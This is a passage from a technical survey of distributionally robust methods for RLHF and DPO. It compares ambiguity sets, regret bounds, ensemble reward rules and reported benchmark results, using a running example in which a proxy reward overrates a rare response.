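The second theoretical argument allows the ranking to be wrong. It compares regret bounds over a set of rewards whose average absolute distance from the proxy is at most $\epsilon$, where the average weights each response by its frequency $\mu$ in the reward model's training data. Both methods must choose from the policies within some distance of the reference policy, and $\pi^*$ is the best of those under the true reward. If the true reward is in the set, the bounds for a single prompt are

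$$\text{DRO:}\;\;2\epsilon\,\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)},\qquad\text{DRRO:}\;\;2\epsilon\,\max_{\pi'}\max_y\frac{|\pi'(y)-\pi^*(y)|}{\mu(y)},$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all the policies in the class that are best under some reward in the set. DRO's bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi^*$, and DRRO's on how well they cover the *differences* between $\pi^*$ and its plausible rivals.

The proof of the second bound starts by bounding DRRO's worst-case regret by that of $\pi^*$. A reward in the set can raise a rival policy's advantage over $\pi^*$ above its value under the proxy by at most $\epsilon$ times the relative coverage coefficient. The proxy can overstate the true advantage by at most the same amount. The rival has no advantage under the true reward, so the regret of $\pi^*$ is at most the sum of these two amounts, which gives the factor of 2.

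The difference between two policies' probabilities for a response can be much smaller than the probabilities themselves. Suppose a response makes up 1% of the data, and every plausible best policy produces it between 10% and 12% of the time. That response contributes at least 10 to the coefficient in DRO's bound but at most 2 to the coefficient in DRRO's.

One poorly covered rival policy is enough to make DRRO's bound looser than DRO's. In the running example, let $\mu$ be the reference policy and allow all policies. A set just large enough to include a worthless C has $\epsilon=0.01$. If C is worthless, $\pi^*$ always gives A, and DRO's bound is $0.02/0.60$, or about 0.03. But the set also includes the proxy, under which always giving C is best, so DRRO's bound is $0.02/0.01=2$, which is vacuous. DRRO's actual regret is also higher. Over this set, DRRO still gives C 75% of the time and has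 a regret of 0.375, while DRO gives C less than 2% of the time and has a regret of 0.01.

This extends beyond the example when all policies are allowed. The best policy for a prompt then gives a single response, so two different best policies have no responses in common and nothing cancels. For one prompt, DRRO's coefficient is at least as large as DRO's unless every reward in the set ranks the same response highest, in which case there is nothing to hedge. Across many prompts, DRRO's coefficient can be smaller if the rewards share a best response on the poorly covered prompts.

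The advantage of relative coverage therefore depends mainly on keeping policies close to the reference policy, where they share much of their probability. Wang and colleagues' algorithm does not enforce this closeness, and in their benchmark its best policy had a KL divergence of about 32 from the starting model. A KL limit of 32 would allow a policy to always give a response that the starting model produces about once in 80 trillion attempts.

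## The case for robustness to shifts in prompts and preference data

A reward model can be accurate for the people and prompts it was trained on and still give wrong scores when the chatbot serves other people with other questions. Researchers who see this as the main danger keep the KL penalty, or the DPO loss that contains it, and add robustness by letting an adversary change the training data, for example the mix of prompts, the mix of users or the labels.

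### Reweighting within a batch

Mandal and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, make three training steps robust: fitting the reward model, optimising the policy, and DPO. The procedure is the same each time:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and compute the current loss on each.
2. Find the weights that make the average loss as large as possible, within a total variation distance $\rho$ of equal weights.
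3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Total variation distance is the share of the weight that has to move to turn one distribution into another. The adversary therefore moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of 16 with $\rho=0.2$, the three easiest examples drop out and the hardest one's weight rises from 6% to 26%. When $\rho$ is above about 0.94, only the hardest example counts.

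In the policy step, the model writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and the loss is the KL penalty minus the proxy reward. The theory uses natural policy gradient, while the experiments use PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, with rescaled rewards. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the policy update, using KL and chi-squared sets over spans of tokens.

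Working in batches makes the adversary weaker. With access to all 400,000 examples at once, it could put weight $\rho$ on the single worst one, but only one of the 25,000 batches of 16 contains that example. Mandal and colleagues bound the difference between the batch objective and the full one by order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. This bound cannot hold in general, because if one example has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0, the difference is close to $\rho$ for any batch size much smaller than the dataset.

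### Groups of users

When the data record who gave each label, the ambiguity set can be every mixture of the groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal D_g).$$

The method is abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation. After sampling each pair, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that pair's group by a factor exponential in the loss, corrects for the group's size, and takes a weighted gradient step. For convex losses, the average of the first $T$ iterates has a worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the lowest possible.

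Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. The preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Over five seeds, a group-weighted method with a squared loss lowered the worst group's loss and raised its accuracy compared with the same method without group weights. They expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

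A model can have a high loss on a group even when it serves that group well. If members of one group agree on 90% of comparisons and members of another on 60%, the lowest losses any model can reach are 0.33 and 0.67. Minimizing worst-case loss therefore keeps putting weight on the second group even after the model has learned its preferences perfectly. Agarwal and Zhang raised this problem of unavoidable noise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead seeks guarantees on how much utility each group gets, even when groups overlap. Treating every combination of $K$ overlapping groups as a separate group could require up to $2^K$ separate learning problems.

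Ramesh and colleagues also prove a limit on what a robust policy step can add. Their prompts include the user's group, so a sufficiently flexible policy can answer each group differently. The ordinary KL-penalised solution is then the best policy for every prompt and group, and therefore for every mixture of them, including the worst. The same argument applies to Mandal and colleagues' prompt distributions, so their robust policy step changes the result only because a real model uses the same weights for all prompts and has to trade some off against others.

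### KL-DPO as a larger KL coefficient

KL-DPO is Xu and colleagues' robust DPO with a KL ambiguity set. The adversary's best weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$ and the temperature $\tau$ depends on the radius. In practice, they choose $\tau$ directly, which amounts to minimising

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big).$$

This has an exact solution if the data follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can fit every comparison. Suppose one response beats another with frequency $f$ and the model predicts $p$. That comparison contributes $f\,p^{-1/\tau}+(1-f)(1-p)^{-1/\tau}$ to the sum, which is smallest when

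$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Every reward difference shrinks by the same factor, so KL-DPO gives exactly the policy that ordinary DPO gives with $\beta(1+1/\tau)$ in place of $\beta$. In the running example, $\tau=1$ turns the $\beta=0.2$ policy into the $\beta=0.4$ policy. C's share falls from 16% to 5%, while B's rises from 4% to 15%. If C is worthless, no KL coefficient gets the regret below 0.086, so no temperature does either.

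Any other benefit must come from limited data or limited model capacity. Both are limited in practice, so the reweighting directs training towards the pairs the model fits worst. Those pairs may come from users who are underrepresented in the data, or they may be mislabelled.

### Wasserstein DPO and three-level robustness

For a Wasserstein set, which also allows small changes to the examples, Xu and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss by adding a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss,

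$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big\|\nabla_{z}\,\ell(z_i)\big\|^2},$$

where $z_i$ is the numerical representation of a preference example. The penalty discourages policies whose loss changes sharply when an example changes slightly. The approximation is accurate when $\rho$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, about the size of ordinary sampling error, so it offers less support for using the method against a large change of users. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the distance between examples may not match what people regard as similar.

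Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, split the set of allowed shifts into three parts, each with its own radius. The adversary can change the mix of groups, perturb the embedding of each prompt, and flip a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels, but it cannot change the responses. Each training step searches for damaging prompt perturbations by gradient ascent, then raises the weights of groups with high losses, and finally updates the policy.

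The effect of label flips has a simple form. Let $M$ be the DPO margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log probability ratios. Since a flip raises the loss by exactly $M$, the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\rho\max\{0,M\}.$$

In ordinary DPO, increasing the margin $M$ always lowers the loss on a consistently labelled pair. With label flips at a rate $\rho$ below one half, the loss is lowest at $M=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 4.6 for $\rho=0.01$. This keeps $M$ finite, but at $\beta=0.1$ the odds between two responses can still change by a factor of about $10^{20}$.

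Papers disagree somewhat about which parts of the data need protection. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only the labels, arguing that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but does not settle disagreements between people. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses robust optimisation to give each preference pair its own scale, which shrinks the reward difference where the preference is ambiguous.

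### Results on shifted data

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They used 400,000 examples for reward models and DPO, and 5,000 for PPO. They tested the policies on held-out data from the same collection and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The table gives scores in per cent. A radius of 0 means ordinary training.

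| Model and method | Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PPO | 0 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Gemma, PPO | 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma, DPO | 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
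| Mistral, DPO | 0.8 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Mistral, DPO | 1.0 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Robust DPO clearly helps on both models, but it also helps on the original distribution, where one would expect robustness to reduce performance. On Gemma at a radius of 0.8, the gain on the original distribution is larger than on either shifted dataset. Each device handled a batch of eight pairs, and that radius puts 93% of a batch's weight on a single pair. So the method may be improving training in general by concentrating on hard pairs. For PPO, the gains at a radius of 0.1 are small, and most larger radii gave scores close to those of ordinary training.

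The evidence for robust reward models is weaker. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, Gemma averaged 72.3% over five runs with ordinary fitting, 72.9% at a radius of 0.2 and 61.0% at 0.4. But single runs on what appears to be the same setup gave 74.6% at 0.4 and 73.4% at 1.0, so the effect of a large radius is unclear. On Mistral, ordinary fitting scored 79.3%, and no robust version matched it.

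Xu and colleagues created shifts by changing the reward that generated the labels. They first trained GPT-2 on preferences for a mixture of fear and anger, mostly fear, and tested it on mixtures with more anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse further from it, while both robust versions stayed stable. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of objectives from a reward model called ArmoRM and tested it on five objectives, three of them new. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. Comparing them with DPO at a larger $\beta$ would test whether their advantage goes beyond the effect of stronger regularisation.

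They also trained larger Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KL-DPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 0.62 to 0.75 and the score on mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22. The score on multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Jian and Yang later trained the same base model with ordinary DPO on different ArmoRM-labelled data and got 0.75 on IFEval and 0.20 on mathematics, so much of the apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

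Jian and Yang created artificial shifts in a dataset of emotional text by changing the proportions of six groups found by clustering, replacing words in prompts with synonyms, and changing the reward used to produce the labels. The table gives the percentage of preference pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly. The group-only version is equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method.

| Method | Original | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All shifts | All shifts, worst group |
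|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

The full method improves accuracy under every shift without reducing it on the original data. But its parts don't consistently help with the shifts they were designed for. Prompt robustness helps more than label robustness when the preferences change, and group robustness doesn't help the worst group when all three shifts occur. This again suggests a general regularising effect.

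On Llama-3.2-1B, Wasserstein DPO had lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO in all five settings, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' results. TPO had the highest average in each. In a separate test with flipped training labels, TPO did best when an attacker flipped many of the pairs with the clearest preferences, while a method designed for random flips did best when the flips were random.

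Most of these scores measure whether a model ranks existing responses correctly, not the quality of the responses it writes itself, where over-optimisation appears.

### What the theorems bound

Most of the theorems concern how closely training on a finite sample approximates minimising the same robust loss on unlimited data. For both KL-DPO and Wasserstein DPO, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with sample size $n$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. They assume that the policy is log-linear, meaning its log probabilities are linear in known features up to normalisation, and that every distribution in the ambiguity set covers all the features.

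Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, improve the rate to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features, under additional technical conditions. The slower rate therefore came from the earlier proof and is not inherent to robustness. They also point out a gap in that proof. The proof shows that the estimated loss is accurate for any fixed policy, but then applies this result to a policy chosen using the same data. Jian and Yang's bound for TPO has the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group.

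Mandal and colleagues' theorems are about optimisation. They give the number of iterations and the batch size sufficient to bring the robust loss, or the worst-case penalised reward, within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum. For reward fitting and DPO, both are of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

None of these results bounds regret under the true reward. With unlimited data, for example, KL-DPO has zero estimation error, but it still produces the policy for $\beta(1+1/\tau)$ and has that policy's regret.

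For a change in prompts, a regret bound is easy to derive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the comparator gives the best response to every prompt, the regret on each prompt is also between 0 and 1. Moving a share $\rho$ of the prompts can then add at most $\rho$ to average regret:

$$\text{regret on shifted prompts}\;\le\;\text{regret on training prompts}+\rho.$$

Over-optimisation can make the first term large even when the prompts don't change at all, as in the running example.

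### Responses missing from the data

An adversary who reweights pairs cannot add responses that nobody compared. *3D-Learning* (2026) explains the general reason: every distribution in a KL or chi-squared set must give probability zero to anything with probability zero in the training data.

In Huang and colleagues' four-response problem, if neither the excellent response nor the worthless one appears in the data, the two candidate reward functions have the same loss on every observed pair, so no reweighting can separate them. Robust DPO can then pick the wrong reward function, just as ordinary DPO can, with the same regret. A Wasserstein set can include pairs with the missing responses, but this doesn't break the tie if both missing responses are equally far from the observed ones.

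Rare responses are a problem even when they do appear in the data. In the running example, C wins about 13 of the 1,000 comparisons if the proxy is right. Removing those 13 produces data in which C always loses, and this takes a KL radius of only 0.013. An adversary could therefore produce the worst case for C even with a small radius, but the adversary in KL-DPO maximises the average loss, which doesn't target C. It gives more weight to surprising results of every kind, which shrinks all reward differences equally and leaves C with the highest reward. An adversary that lowered the policy's value instead would single out C, as in the objectives that take the worst plausible reward.

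Having people label new responses collected during training would fill the gap. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* relies partly on this when it argues that repeated rounds of DPO make uncertainty about prompts and responses less important. Sahu and Wells also sample new responses from the current policy in every round, but they score them with a reward model. Their analysis treats the reward model's errors as random noise that averages to zero for each pair of responses. A proxy that consistently overrates C violates that assumption, and scoring new samples with it repeats the error.

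## Choosing the ambiguity set and paying for its size

Every robust guarantee so far assumes that the true reward is in the ambiguity set, which is a reason to make the set large. But a larger set also lets the adversary choose from more rewards under which a good policy scores badly, so the guarantee weakens and the policy becomes more conservative. The set's shape matters as much as its radius, because a good set is wide where the data constrain the reward only weakly and narrow everywhere else.

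### Weighted and unweighted sets

In the running example, an unweighted $\ell_1$ ball needs a radius of 1 to include the world where C is worthless. A ball that weights each error by the reference policy,

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big|r(y)-\hat r(y)\big|\le\epsilon,$$

needs a radius of only 0.01, because C makes up 1% of responses. Both balls only just reach that world, but they differ greatly in what else they contain. The unweighted ball also lets the adversary change A's reward by 1. The weighted ball lets A's reward change by at most $0.01/0.60$, or 0.017. For a value-robust policy, the bound on regret against "always A" falls from 1 to 0.017.

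Wang and colleagues use a weighted set in their coverage bounds and an unweighted one in their algorithm. They connect the two by noting that an unweighted ball lies inside the weighted ball of the same radius. This containment holds, but the resulting bound is very loose because a weighted ball of radius 1 allows an error of 100 on C.

Under the weighted ball, a policy's worst-case value is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\epsilon\,\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

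If the largest allowed ratio is $m$, the best policy gives the top-scoring response $m$ times its reference probability, then does the same for the next response, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reference policy restricted to its best $1/m$ of responses, as ranked by the proxy. AI safety researchers call such a policy a quantiliser. In the example, the best policy drops B and keeps A and C in their original ratio of 60 to 1, so C gets a probability of 0.016, compared with 0.50 under the unweighted ball.

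The exact radius also matters less, because any weighted radius from 0.005 to 0.31 gives this same policy. Below 0.005, the set no longer contains a world where C is worth less than A, and the policy becomes "always C". Above 0.31, it becomes the reference policy. If an unweighted ball is too large, the policy gives all three responses equally often, which is worse than the reference policy if C is worthless and better if C is good.

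Weighting does not help the regret-robust policy, which gives C 75% of the time under both balls because both still contain a world where C is worth 2. A developer who knows that no response can be worth more than 1 can exclude that world from the set. This cap lowers C's share to 51% under the weighted ball. Under the unweighted ball, C's share stays at 75% because the adversary can cut A's reward instead of raising C's.

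### All the policies side by side

The table lists the policies computed so far, in order of how often they give C.

| Objective | A | B | C | Regret if C is worth 0 | Regret if C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-robust, two candidate rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Value-robust, weighted ball, radius 0.01 | 0.984 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
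| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.828 | 0.148 | 0.024 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Value-robust, correlation 0.92 | 0.968 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| KL, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.959 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| KL-DPO, $\beta=0.2$, $\tau=1$ | 0.804 | 0.150 | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.929 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
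| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, correlation 0.92 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.934 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| KL, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.796 | 0.042 | 0.162 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Value-robust, unweighted ball, radius 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Value-robust, unweighted ball, radius 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regret-robust, two candidate rewards | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
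| Regret-robust, unweighted ball, radius 3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.492 | 0 | 0.508 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.288 | 0.001 | 0.711 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Regret-robust, either ball that just includes a worthless C | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Regret-robust, unweighted ball, radius 0.75 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Proxy alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

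In every row, the first regret is $0.5-0.5\,\pi(A)$ and the second is $1-\pi(C)-0.5\,\pi(A)$, so they add up to 0.5 plus the probability of B. The only improvement that helps in both worlds is therefore to stop giving B. Once B is gone, each objective leads to a point on the same line, and moving along that line lowers one regret by exactly as much as it raises the other.

So no set is best for both worlds. Someone minimising expected regret would always give A if they think C is more likely worthless than good, and always give C if they think the opposite. Splitting probability between A and C makes sense only for people who want to limit the worst case or have no view on the odds.

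### Ensembles and the effective reward

A developer who cannot write down a set of rewards can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive the usual ways of combining the scores from a single robust objective. For each response, let $p$ be the distribution of its reward, for instance the scores from the members of an ensemble. An adversary may replace $p$ by any other distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The amount the adversary minimises can be written as

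$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],\qquad Q^*\propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}.$$

This is the rearrangement that gave the KL-penalised policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The minimum is at $Q=Q^*$, which shifts weight towards the low scores, and leaves the effective reward

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

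Training then uses $\tilde r$ in place of the proxy. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean of the scores, and as $\beta$ goes to zero, it approaches their minimum. If the scores are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Practitioners already used all three rules, but tuned the variance weight by hand.

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two could differ. A single reward model that scores a response at $r$ multiplies the response's odds by $e^{r/\beta}$. With a shared $\beta$, the effective reward multiplies the odds by the harmonic mean of the members' factors, while averaging the scores multiplies them by the geometric mean.

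Suppose half the members score C at 0 and half at 1, and $\beta=0.2$. Their factors are 1 and 148. The harmonic mean is 2, which gives C 0.3% of the probability, and the geometric mean is 12, which gives it 1.6%. A single model that scores C at 1 would give it 16%, so most of the protection comes from averaging the scores. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule from a Bayesian argument without an adversary. This rule amounts to the arithmetic mean, which is 75 here and gives C 9%.

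The Gaussian formula fails in this case because it puts C's effective reward at $0.5-0.25/0.4=-0.125$, which is below the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

### Errors that all members share

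None of these rules can detect a mistake that every member makes. If each member overrates C by the same amount $s$, C's minimum score rises by $s$, and so does its effective reward at every $\beta$. When every member scores C at 1, there is no disagreement to penalise, and C gets the same 16% as with one model.

Such agreement is likely when the members learn from the same labels. If C wins most of its dozen comparisons with A by luck, models that differ only in their random seed will all overrate C. Training each member on a different random resample of the pairs would reveal some of this sampling error, but not a bias in the labels themselves, such as a preference for longer answers.

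The members can also share errors because they start from the same pretrained model. In the ensembles that need the least compute, the members share all the frozen layers and differ only in the last one. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensemble members shared failure modes, and in which taking the minimum did worse than taking the mean when an ensemble was small or its members were correlated. Wang and colleagues built a more diverse ensemble from five different pretrained encoders, but trained all five on the same labelled pairs.

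Even when members disagree, how much they disagree has to match the real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference labels make this harder, since a response preferred by 51% of people and one preferred by 99% can get the same label. They suggest recording how confident the annotators are and fitting the reward models with a loss that preserves that confidence, such as the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probability).

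### Sets built from the comparison graph

One can also compute the uncertainty directly from the number of comparisons. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, treat the responses to a prompt as points in a graph and link $i$ and $j$ with a weight $N_{ij}$, the number of times people compared them. With $e=\hat r-r^*$ for the proxy's error, their set contains the rewards for which

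$$\sum_{i<j}N_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)^2\le\omega^2.$$

The left side is the quadratic form of the graph's Laplacian matrix $L$. It gives more weight to errors between responses that people compared more often. If the pairs come from the reference policy, $N_{ij}$ is about $2n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)$, so the sum is about $2n$ times the variance of the error under that policy. The ambiguity set then has the same shape as the one that gives the chi-squared penalty, but the data determine its size.

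Ahmed and colleagues prove that the set contains the true reward with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$\omega^2=\frac{c}{\gamma^2}\Big(K+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of responses, $c$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ over the allowed reward differences $z$. They then replace this ellipsoid by a separate interval for each response, with half-width $\kappa(y)=\omega\sqrt{(L^\dagger)_{yy}}$, where $L^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$. The worst case in those intervals subtracts $\kappa(y)$ from each reward, so the robust policy is the ordinary KL-penalised one times $e^{-\kappa(y)/\beta}$, renormalised. A developer can therefore apply it to a finished DPO model without retraining.

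The separate intervals discard much of the information in the graph. With 1,000 pairs in the example, $c=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and reward differences of at most 1, the penalty is 0.97 for A and 1.87 for C, only about twice as large even though A is 60 times more common.

The cause is the convention that fixes the additive constant. Ahmed and colleagues make the rewards for each prompt sum to zero, so an error of 1 on C alone becomes an error of $\tfrac23$ on C and $-\tfrac13$ on A and on B. A's interval then has to cover an error about C. If the convention instead sets the reference policy's average reward to zero, the penalties become 0.23 and 2.77, a ratio of 12. Both conventions describe the same preferences but lead to different policies.

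The theorem is also difficult to apply to language models because it requires a connected comparison graph for every prompt. Preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, which leaves every other response isolated, including whatever the trained model will write. A reward model can generalise between similar responses, but the graph does not take similarity into account.

In a gridworld test by Ahmed and colleagues, the robust policy earned 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, with 73% fewer constraint violations. Their language-model test provides no evidence about the graph-based set, because it replaces the graph with a score based on how strongly the DPO model favours the preferred response over the rejected one. In that test, preference accuracy stayed at 58%, and the gap between the two responses' log probabilities rose from 22.0 to 23.1.

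### Setting the radius

Researchers have tried four ways to choose the radius, and most of them rely on something that stands in for the true reward.

**Confidence bounds** need only the data and some assumptions, but they tend to be loose. The penalties above are as large as the whole range of rewards, while the ordinary 95% interval for the difference between A and B would be about ±0.2.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves similar bounds for datasets in which people rate several responses to each prompt. Fitting the ratings directly gives a bound that includes the squared error of the best reward function the model can express. Nobody knows that error in advance, and its worst-case value is too large to be useful. Fitting differences between ratings for the same prompt removes the part of that error that comes from prompts having different average ratings. Errors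 about the responses themselves remain, so if the model cannot represent the true reward, the confidence set can still exclude it.

Their bounds also include a term that shrinks with the number of prompts but not when people rate more responses to the same prompts. A radius calculated from the total number of labels, as if each came from a new prompt, would therefore be too small.

Liu and colleagues chose the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the true reward by grid search, since they know of no principled method. They trained a policy for each value and mainly compared worst-case scores. But they computed each score over that policy's own ambiguity set, and raising $\rho$ improves the score of any fixed policy with a positive average proxy reward. On the tomato task, $\rho=0.2$ had the best score, at −0.72, yet they used 0.4, which scored −1.37. The policy trained at 0.4 entered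 situations unknown to the reference policy about 200 times less often, so the choice involved some judgement. The table shows how much a wrong choice lowers the true reward.

| Correlation used in training | Traffic | Tomato |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −1,313 | 7.79 |
| 0.3 | −750 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | 8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | 7.38 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | 6.65 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | 0.16 |
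| 0.8 | −1,359 | 1.02 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 5.96 |

Only two of these eight settings beat the reference policy on traffic, and five do on tomatoes. Setting the correlation too low was about as harmful as setting it too high. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, which fits the results on these two tasks but has little other evidence to support it.

A developer could instead estimate the correlation by asking people to rate responses from the reference policy. Random noise in the ratings would lower the estimate and so make the set larger, which is the safer error. But rare responses are again a problem. In the example, the correlation is 0.92 if C is worthless and 1 if C is good, but a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of not including C. The estimate would then be 1, and the resulting policy would always give C.

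Wang and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot sample. They score some of the initial policy's responses with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and use the average difference to set the radius. They then tune the other settings on held-out prompts, with the stronger model as the judge. A developer who could afford to run the stronger model throughout training could simply train against it, so the method makes more sense when the judge is expensive, such as a panel of experts.

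The radius of a weighted ball is also easier to estimate from a pilot sample, because it is the average error over responses from the reference policy, 0.01 in the example. The radius of an unweighted ball is the total error over all possible responses, which is 1. Multiplying the sample average by the number of responses gives only 0.03, because the error is on C, which the sample rarely contains. A group of 16 responses misses C 85% of the time.

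**Growth with KL drift** widens the set as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The drift is measurable, but someone has to choose how much the radius grows per unit of KL. Wang and colleagues chose a coefficient of 10, the largest they tried, and used no base value in their runs with a growing radius. Their best policy peaked at a KL divergence of about 32, where the radius is around 300 for a group of 16 responses. This allows an average error of nearly 20 per response, while the proxy reward had risen by only 2.5. A set that wide rules out very little, so the coefficient works more like an ordinary tuning parameter than an estimate of uncertainty.

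KL drift is also a poor indicator of whether a change is dangerous. "Always A" has a KL divergence of 0.5 and "always C" has 4.6, so a radius that grows with drift does assign more risk to C. But the same KL divergence can come from many small changes to common responses or from one large change to a rare one. Weighted sets account for this difference without a growing radius, because the possible error already increases with the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

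A developer without access to the true reward can use confidence bounds and measure drift, but cannot calibrate how the radius should grow with drift. Estimating a correlation or a weighted radius requires a sample of trusted ratings, which is realistic for most companies. The ratings are more useful if some cover responses from the trained policy. If the ambiguity set contains the true reward, the trained policy must improve on the reference policy by at least the guaranteed amount. Ratings that clearly show a smaller improvement therefore prove that the set excludes the true reward, but a larger improvement does not prove that the set contains it, because the set may still be wrong about other responses.

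### What caution costs when the proxy is right

If C is worth 1, the value-robust policy for the weighted ball earns 0.51 out of a possible 1. This is better than the reference policy's 0.31, but it misses most of the possible gain. The regret-robust policy earns 0.875 in this world, but only by losing much more in the other one.

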